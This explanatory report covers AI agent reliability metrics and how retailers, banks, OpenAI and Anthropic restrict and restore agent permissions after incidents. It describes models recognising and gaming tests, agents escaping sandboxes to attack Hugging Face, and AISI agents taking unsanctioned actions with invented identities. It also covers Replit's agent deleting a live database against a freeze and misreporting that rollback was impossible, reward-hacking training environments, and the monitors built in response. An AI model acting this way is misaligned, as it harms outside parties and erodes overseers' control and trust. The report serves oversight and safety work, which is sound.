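The consistency of an agent's results can be measured by running each task several times, calculating its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. Suppose one refund agent always succeeds on 80% of request types and always fails on the other 20%, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every type. Both succeed 80% of the time overall, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A retailer can use the first agent by sending the request types it fails on to clerks, but would have to check everything the second agent does.

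Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, even as accuracy rose. The models mostly handled tool failures well but remained sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might produce different results. In simulated customer service, where the agents issued refunds and changed bookings, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Newer models broke the rules much less often.

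The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the others in that set had errors. A language model judged the violations, and the study used one type of agent software for each set of tasks. The retailer can't take a failure rate from these results, but it can use them to help decide what to measure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average, much as AWS gives it a separate minimum. They suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to live work, and that it should demand more when nobody reviews the agent's output.

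### Where the evidence can come from

An organisation that won't let an agent act freely can still learn something about how it would act. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how realistic they are and who is harmed when the agent fails.

| Method | With the refund agent | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox test | It pays refunds in a copy of the system | How it uses broad permissions | Customers and fraudsters can't react |
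| Proposals only | It recommends a decision on each live request, and a clerk decides | How it handles real requests | Its decisions have no consequences of their own |
| Adversarial test | Testers try to trick it into paying | Whether particular attacks work | Testers can miss an attack |
| Small share of live traffic | It settles 1% of requests alone | What happens after it acts | Real customers bear the errors |

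A crude sandbox can make an agent look safer than it is. Taneja and Weber gave an agent packages of instructions that included risky steps, such as downloading and running code from the internet. In the first version of their experiment, the agent attempted a risky step with four of 54 packages. In a later version it did so with 23 of 53, and their permission system stopped it every time. They think the number rose mainly because commands really ran in the later version, though they can't be certain because they had changed other things too. In a pilot where commands didn't run, the agent used up its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the risky step.

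Letting the agent only propose actions, often called shadow mode, avoids some of this because the requests are real. *From Determinism to Delegation* lists it as an early stage of graduated trust. The retailer could collect 1,000 comparisons a day this way. It would help if clerks made their decisions before seeing the agent's, since otherwise some will just agree with it. A disagreement isn't always the agent's error, so somebody has to decide which was right.

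Adversarial tests are designed to find the worst case, so their results don't estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. The tests are more useful for finding permissions that the agent shouldn't have at all.

With live traffic, the retailer can gather evidence faster only by risking more wrong payments per day. At 1% of requests, the agent settles ten a day and needs a month to reach 300. If its true error rate is 5%, it makes about one wrong payment every two days. At 10% of requests, it reaches 300 in three days but makes about five wrong payments a day. The requests should be a random sample, because a clerk who chooses them will tend to give the agent the easy ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, requires rollout controls and triggers for reversing the rollout as conditions for greater autonomy.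 This is a design rule, not a measured result, but the retailer could apply it by deciding beforehand which errors would end the trial.

None of the methods is enough by itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 documented incidents and finds some failures that approval checkpoints would miss and others that safety benchmarks would miss. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how the organisation had deployed the agent as well as on the model. The retailer should therefore be careful about relying on another company's good results, even if both use the same model.

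### Agents that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the agent would behave the same way at work. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions against their instructions. OpenAI reported that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. It warned that the models had also become better at recognising tests, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from behaving better when they suspected one. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the same warning.

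Both models are now old, and newer ones are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked tests above real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial model families the newest model did best. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

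Evidence on whether models recognize tests without being asked is less complete. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an analysis of a model's internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

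It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in hazardous simulated tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others, but the study found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

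Comparing episodes this way can't establish cause, because the more obvious tests may also be easier. Experiments that manipulate recognition are better evidence, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and another in which this had at most small effects on models' answers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again describes the effects on behaviour as modest but considers the trend worth watching.

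The problem is probably smaller for a refund agent than for a model facing an elaborate moral dilemma. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that if the test tasks match the real ones, whatever makes the agent suspicious in the test will also make it suspicious at work, so the test still represents real use. An agent can easily recognise an invented customer called "Test User" with order number 12345, but it should find it much harder to tell old requests mixed into the day's queue from new ones.

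### A test with the internet left open

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the agents' full abilities, it gave them much broader access than most companies would, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but the person in charge of the project refused. AISI's investigation has found no evidence of real-world harm.

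Ten of 122 is 8%, but a company couldn't use this as a failure rate. The exercise was about attacking computer systems, some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

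The exercise does show why the breadth of access in a test matters. Agents without an internet connection could not have done any of this, so a clean record from such a test would have been worthless as evidence about open access. The number of runs matters too. Even if the runs had been independent, with problems occurring in 8% of them, there would have been a 43% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

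AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires an active justification for giving agents internet access, which had been the default in this type of exercise.

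## How does tightening after an incident work in companies that use agents?

AISI gave its agents open internet access by default, and many ordinary companies give theirs about as much freedom. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

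The survey appears to come from Illumio, whose vice president interprets the results for Zorz. Illumio sells software for containing break-ins, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The 70% also covers very different permissions, since a company that lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it rewrite live systems. Roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work, which better measures how many accept a broad permission.

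Many of these companies never chose to start with broad permissions. In the survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Some of them probably write down what an agent may do only after an incident.

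### From the first sign to the revoked password

In a full response, the company detects the harm, stops the agent, revokes its credentials, keeps the work going by other means, finds the cause, changes the rule, and decides which permissions to give back. Most figures on how well companies do this come from security vendors, who have a reason to find problems and whose surveys ask different questions. The figures are still good enough to show where the delays are.

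Trellix, one of these vendors, surveyed 600 heads of information security about insider incidents, meaning harm caused by people or software with legitimate access. The respondents estimated that detecting an incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). People caused 72% of the incidents, so the times for agents alone could differ.

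In 15 hours, the refund agent would handle 625 requests. Suppose one request in 200 is a duplicate from a second email address, so the agent makes five double payments a day. If the retailer took 15 hours to respond, the agent would make about three double payments in that time. The accountant didn't notice until the third week, by which time there would be about 100. With a slow fault like this, the retailer gains far more from noticing sooner than from stopping the agent faster. But an agent that deletes a database does all the damage in seconds, so even a quick response comes too late.

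In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it. Each extra hour of delay may therefore do more damage than the last.

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, asked 202 IT and security decision-makers at large organisations about agents that had acted outside their intended scope. According to TechInformed, 29% reported measurable harm and 36% a near miss. If a company tightens permissions only after harm, it fails to use near misses as warnings. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. At about 4% of the organisations, a customer or outside partner was the first to notice the action.

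The next step is to stop the agent. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, 58% had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, but only 6% could do so within an hour. Nearly all (97%) ran agents that call other agents, so a company may stop one agent while others carry on with the work it gave them.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause new errors. If the retailer halts its agent after it makes a payment but before it closes the case, a clerk will find an open request the next morning and may pay it again. Somebody has to compare the open cases with the bank's records before the clerks take over.

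An agent's credentials still work after the agent stops. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that let its tools into other systems, and a restarted copy of the agent or a thief could use them. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, found that organisations take 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, as Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports. This is partly because other services may depend on the same credential and fail without it, and partly because agents often borrow a person's identity. In the same survey, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, so revoking the agent's access may lock out the engineer as well. Giving each agent its own identity is easy before an incident and very hard during one, but only 17% of organisations in Gravitee's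 survey had done it.

Meanwhile, the refund requests keep coming. Having started the agent with broad permissions, the retailer moved most of its clerks to other work. If a clerk can settle 100 requests a day, the retailer needs ten clerks back by the next morning. If it can't find them, the managers will want to switch the agent on again before anyone knows what went wrong. One compromise is to let the agent recommend decisions while clerks make the payments. This is risky if the clerks trust the recommendations, because the agent will still recommend paying the duplicates.

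### Finding the cause and changing the rule

To find the cause, investigators need to know what the agent did. Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations, and 46% in the financial sector, had at some point been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. Gravitee reports that only one in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago. The retailer would need records going back three weeks to find everyone it had paid twice.

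An agent that can write to its own log can also alter or delete it, so companies should keep the log where the agent has no access. They should also be wary of relying on the agent's own account of what it did. In autumn 2026 the journalist Jason Aten said that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, had read his private messages without permission. When he asked how, Muse answered that it had read the notifications on his screen. Meta denied both the unauthorised access and Muse's explanation, and one of its executives said that Muse had become confused, according to РБК-Україна's *Заплутався і прочитав*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. Muse's answer had not resolved the dispute, which was still open.

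Once investigators know the cause, the company can write a rule that fits it. In the retailer's case, the fault involved second requests for the same order, so the company could send only those to a clerk and let the agent pay the rest. Without a usable log, the managers can't tell which refunds are safe and will probably stop them all. A rule can also be too narrow. If the retailer blocks only second requests sent by email, a customer who emails once and phones once may still get two payments.

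It makes sense to start with a wide ban and narrow it as the investigation proceeds, provided someone actually revisits the ban. In Gravitee's survey, 17% of respondents said they had changed nothing after an incident.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. The agent could change the app's live database directly. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes, but no technical control enforced the instruction. The agent deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

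The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the rollback function himself and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have treated a reversible action as irreversible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised on X and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan and chat without touching the code. The agent could still change and delete things in the development copy, so it kept most of its usefulness. Masad's wording doesn't suggest that Replit meant to give the agent back its power over live data.

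### Kiro and AWS, reported in February 2026

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their spending, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment.

Amazon published a reply that blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption affected one service in one region. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It did not announce a ban on Kiro, so there was no permission to restore.

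Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame. But the two accounts are fairly compatible, because an agent can choose a drastic step and a badly set permission can allow it. The diagnosis matters because if Amazon had banned Kiro and left the access controls unchanged, an engineer could have done the same damage with another tool or by hand. Peer review guards against both, though every change must then wait for a second engineer.

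### Muse, September 2026

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE, before Muse acts, the software around it checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user only if there is none. A user's answer to one prompt can therefore determine whether many later actions are allowed.

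Later that month, technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, he received an automatic reply at 9:27 saying "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available, and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a bad rating. Robb learned of the arrangement only afterwards, when Muse reported that things had gone wrong. The price is unclear. NDTV Profit describes a listing for CA$15, while Mint describes an offer of $600 and mentions an error in how the price appeared.

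At first nobody outside Meta knew whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported on 28 September that Meta was still investigating. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, and that he had assumed it would still check with him about offers. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer. An earlier Mint article, *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, had already distinguished permission for a task from approval of each action in it.

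Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse agreed. This restriction addresses the problem and still lets Muse answer buyers' questions. But like Lemkin's freeze, it is only an instruction. Unless Robb also changed the setting, "Always" still applied. Meta promised a clearer prompt but didn't say it would narrow the permission.

In all three cases the agent had broader permissions than the person in charge believed. Lemkin thought he had frozen the database, the AWS engineer's access was wider than expected, and Robb thought Muse would ask. An organisation that relies on tightening after incidents may therefore be mistaken at the start about what it will have to tighten. Three well-publicised cases can't show how often this happens.

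### Banks that reacted to other companies' incidents

A company can also tighten permissions after an incident at another company. Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting their AI agents (BNN Bloomberg, *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026). The banks were reacting to incidents at technology firms, above all the July attack in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No bank had suffered such an incident. Several set up teams to study how the models had got round their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

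The fullest version of the story, in Hindustan Times, describes these limits, all from unnamed sources:

- **Credentials:** banks give agents fewer of them, keep passwords out of their reach, and are studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials.
- **Systems:** they separate agents from critical systems, and test environments from daily operations.
- **Running time and volume:** they limit how long an agent can keep working and how much work it can do.
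- **Records:** they keep activity logs where agents can't change them, and record whether a person approved each action.

A limit on running time is useful because it stops an agent even if no one has noticed a fault. If the refund agent had to stop every two hours, it would settle about 83 requests between stops. But the limit only helps if someone looks at the results before restarting the agent.

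The banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. A sudden stop can disrupt operations, which the retailer considered only after its agent had stopped, so the banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

Some of these controls existed before July, and three sources said the banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed. The incidents seem to have sped up work that was partly under way. Banks were already stricter with other companies' agents, which they blocked from making transactions in customers' accounts.

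A bank that restricts its agents after another company's incident doesn't have to suffer its own first, but the agents it restricts may not have the same fault. One unnamed source said the Hugging Face attack had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models, but this is one person's impression, without figures for delayed projects or lost savings. It is also hard to tell what the restrictions prevented, because there were no earlier bank incidents to compare with. The sources described no conditions for lifting the restrictions.

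### Giving permissions back

A good restoration rule states what must happen before the agent regains a permission. It should name the cause of the incident, require a test of the fix, limit what the agent gets back at first, and set a date for the next review.

| Part of the rule | With the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Cause found | The agent recognised customers by email address, so a second address looked like a second customer |
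| Fix tested | The host now checks each order for an earlier refund, and the retailer replays the known duplicates |
| Scope limited | The agent pays first refunds up to $50, and a clerk handles any order that already has one |
| Review date | After 30 days, the head of customer service must extend, change or lift the remaining restrictions |

The retailer knows what to test for, so it can quickly test the fix by replaying 100 known duplicates instead of waiting 20 days for that many to appear in live traffic. If the agent and the new check handle them all correctly, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate with such requests is about 3%, or about one double payment a week at five duplicates a day. The replay only covers the fault that the accountant found, so the retailer has good reason to start with small refunds again.

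Without a review date, a restriction can easily become permanent. A manager who lifts it will take the blame if the agent fails again, whereas keeping it makes thousands of customers each wait only a little longer. The agent also can't build a record of making payments properly while it isn't allowed to make any. After a year or two, the people who remember the reason for the restriction may have left. This is reasoning rather than a measured result, and a company that badly needs the agent may well make the opposite mistake and restore everything too soon. Broad permissions often last through neglect too. Global Security Mag reports that many organisations rely on permissions that nobody has revisited since the agent was installed.

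*Security Autonomy Matrix*, a planning table for security teams, covers part of the tightening process. For each workflow, the team records how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and which events reopen the decision. A restriction also needs a review date, because an agent that isn't allowed to do anything will rarely cause an event that reopens the decision.

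What happens on that date can depend on the stakes. A restriction on small refunds could lapse unless somebody argues for keeping it. A restriction on irreversible actions should stay until a named person decides to lift it, and that person should have to give a reason for lifting or keeping it.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make parts of this response compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. If a system doesn't comply with the Act, its provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

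Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, because a hurried repair to an agent could destroy evidence.

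An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A bank's lending agent could well fall under the first date. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer will have to write its own rules for stopping and restoring it.

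## How have AI laboratories widened and narrowed their own agents' permissions?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own rules for stopping and restoring agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their agents several times and later restored much of the access they had removed. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose.

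Most of these agents ran on unreleased models that staff were using internally, evaluating or still training. In one training method, reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model often runs code and uses other tools in these attempts, so a company that pauses such training also withdraws an agent's permissions.

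### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its April freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only let less careful ones overtake it. Anthropic still thinks partly in these terms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole industry. It says industry-wide pacing needs coordination between companies and government, and it wants a verifiable mechanism as soon as possible.

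The argument against the change is that the old pledge put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue. A competitor's progress does not affect whether Anthropic's safeguards work, and if every laboratory waits for the others to stop, none will. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it halted parts of its work later in the year. But a voluntary pause depends on the judgement of managers who also want to release the next model.

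Anthropic imposed its first large restriction of the year in April, months before it learned of any break-in by its models. It was producing RL environments (training tasks with their surroundings and scoring) faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It froze all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before entering another training run. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

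The freeze restricted Anthropic's staff more than its agents, but the rule for lifting it was unusually clear because each environment had to qualify separately. The rule still depended on the reviewers, and Anthropic found that some of them had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had allowed only limited internal use of the model, in a sandbox and under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model worked around restrictions that had made earlier models give up, and once published its results on a public site after being told to share them only internally.

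OpenAI then paused internal access. It hasn't said how long the pause lasted, only that access had been back for several weeks by 20 July. In the meantime it trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it before the model continues. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result nobody would approve. The refund agent has a similar weakness if the host checks each refund separately, since 40 refunds of $49 to the same address would each pass a $50 limit.

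Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access and reported no serious circumvention afterwards.

This is the kind of restoration test the retailer used when it replayed its duplicate refunds, but OpenAI gives no counts. The counts matter because a monitor that caught every harmful action in 30 independent replays could still miss nearly 10% of such actions, by the 95% confidence limit used for the refund agent. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

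The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every process it was able to end on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. A company that counts near misses would probably consider that more serious than a minor fault.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running cyber security evaluations with agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. By 4 July the agents had caused an outage in one of the company's internal services. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service before resuming the evaluations.

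Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

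The evaluations had therefore restarted at most about a week before the attack, on the basis of repairs to known faults. The agents' formal permissions had made little difference, because the agents could do more than OpenAI had meant to allow.

OpenAI then imposed several restrictions, which ended at different times:

- **Running code:** immediately after the attack, it stopped its strongest models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume.
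- **Astra:** on 7 August it paused all internal work with Astra, its next model, that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.
- **Training for release:** it paused RL on the latest models intended for release for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August.
- **The largest training run:** it kept its biggest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

Unlike the other restrictions, the one on Astra gave a more capable model fewer permissions because of what it might do with them. Astra had taken no part in the attack, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that new tests had left the company unable to rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

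OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring during the August pause. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or other use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models.

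Under the new monitoring, OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after the first sign, long enough for a fast agent to do serious damage. But the rule does put the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities.

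On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight, before starting the largest run. It started the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company had by then put new safety and security requirements in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

The same post includes test results that could count as evidence of alignment. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI doesn't present these results as the reason for the restart. They are also weaker evidence about the future versions of Astra that the restarted run was for, because more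 training can change how a model behaves.

### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. Anthropic had been running cyber security evaluations since February 2025, mostly in environments without an internet connection. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner had left internet access open by mistake, and the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full abilities. Days later AISI reported the unsanctioned actions in its own exercise.

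Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped using higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic paused only this riskier part of its RL, while OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) nevertheless presented the two companies' pauses as counterparts.

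By 31 August the position was as follows:

| Work | Status | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, plus stronger sandboxes for high-risk work |
| External cyber evaluations | Resumed | Partners follow a set of rules on isolation, scope and monitoring |
| Most RL | Resumed | A similar monitor in the higher-risk environments |
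| Some high-risk RL environments | Paused | A manual review |
| Other high-risk RL environments | Paused | An updated version of the monitor |

The rules require partners to test the sandbox repeatedly. Before a run, the partner should let the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. The partner should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models were told that they had no access, which may have led them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

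Anthropic also searched recent transcripts of its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had used various configuration errors, but had not compromised any outside systems.

It is harder to show that the models themselves have improved. In a follow-up on the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a badly configured task with no permitted solution.

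To test whether flawed training contributed to the incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. This supports the company's suspicion about flawed training and gives a clear reason for the manual reviews. It doesn't establish, and Anthropic doesn't claim, that removing the flaws would have prevented the break-ins.

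### Releasing Astra in stages

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it planned to widen access to the model's strongest cyber functions over time. It had already concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It decided to release the model generally with safeguards that block dangerous requests, but to limit those functions to a small group of testers at first. Others would get them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

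OpenAI published some evidence for the general release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are also further filters outside the model. Astra never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

The second stage has no published threshold. OpenAI gave the order in which groups would get the advanced functions, but it didn't say what the first testers had to find, or fail to find, before the next group could join. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether evidence or demand will decide when access widens. There will certainly be demand, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue.

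OpenAI also expects to loosen Astra's safeguards. A monitor can stop a task that looks unauthorised, and users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. The company said the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and that it would adjust them to interrupt legitimate work less often. It has been tuning the monitor on its long-running model for the same purpose. Complaints alone would push the company towards looser settings, because people notice wrong refusals far sooner than wrong permissions, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out.

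### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the access to 2 September, but that doesn't fit well with the 11-day pause OpenAI described, which ended on 1 October.

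During the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any RL run at the frontier. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Still, staff would have to justify training beforehand, just as they have to justify wider permissions for an agent that starts with narrow ones.

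OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had moved frontier training to offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the attacking agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down, then resumed training and internal use.

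OpenAI's main reassurance, quoted in The Tribune, was that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This fairly narrow claim doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would catch. Those easy routes are tolerable only if someone responds to the alert in time.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the attacks also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI told its maintainers, who released updated versions, so the pause benefited other companies too.

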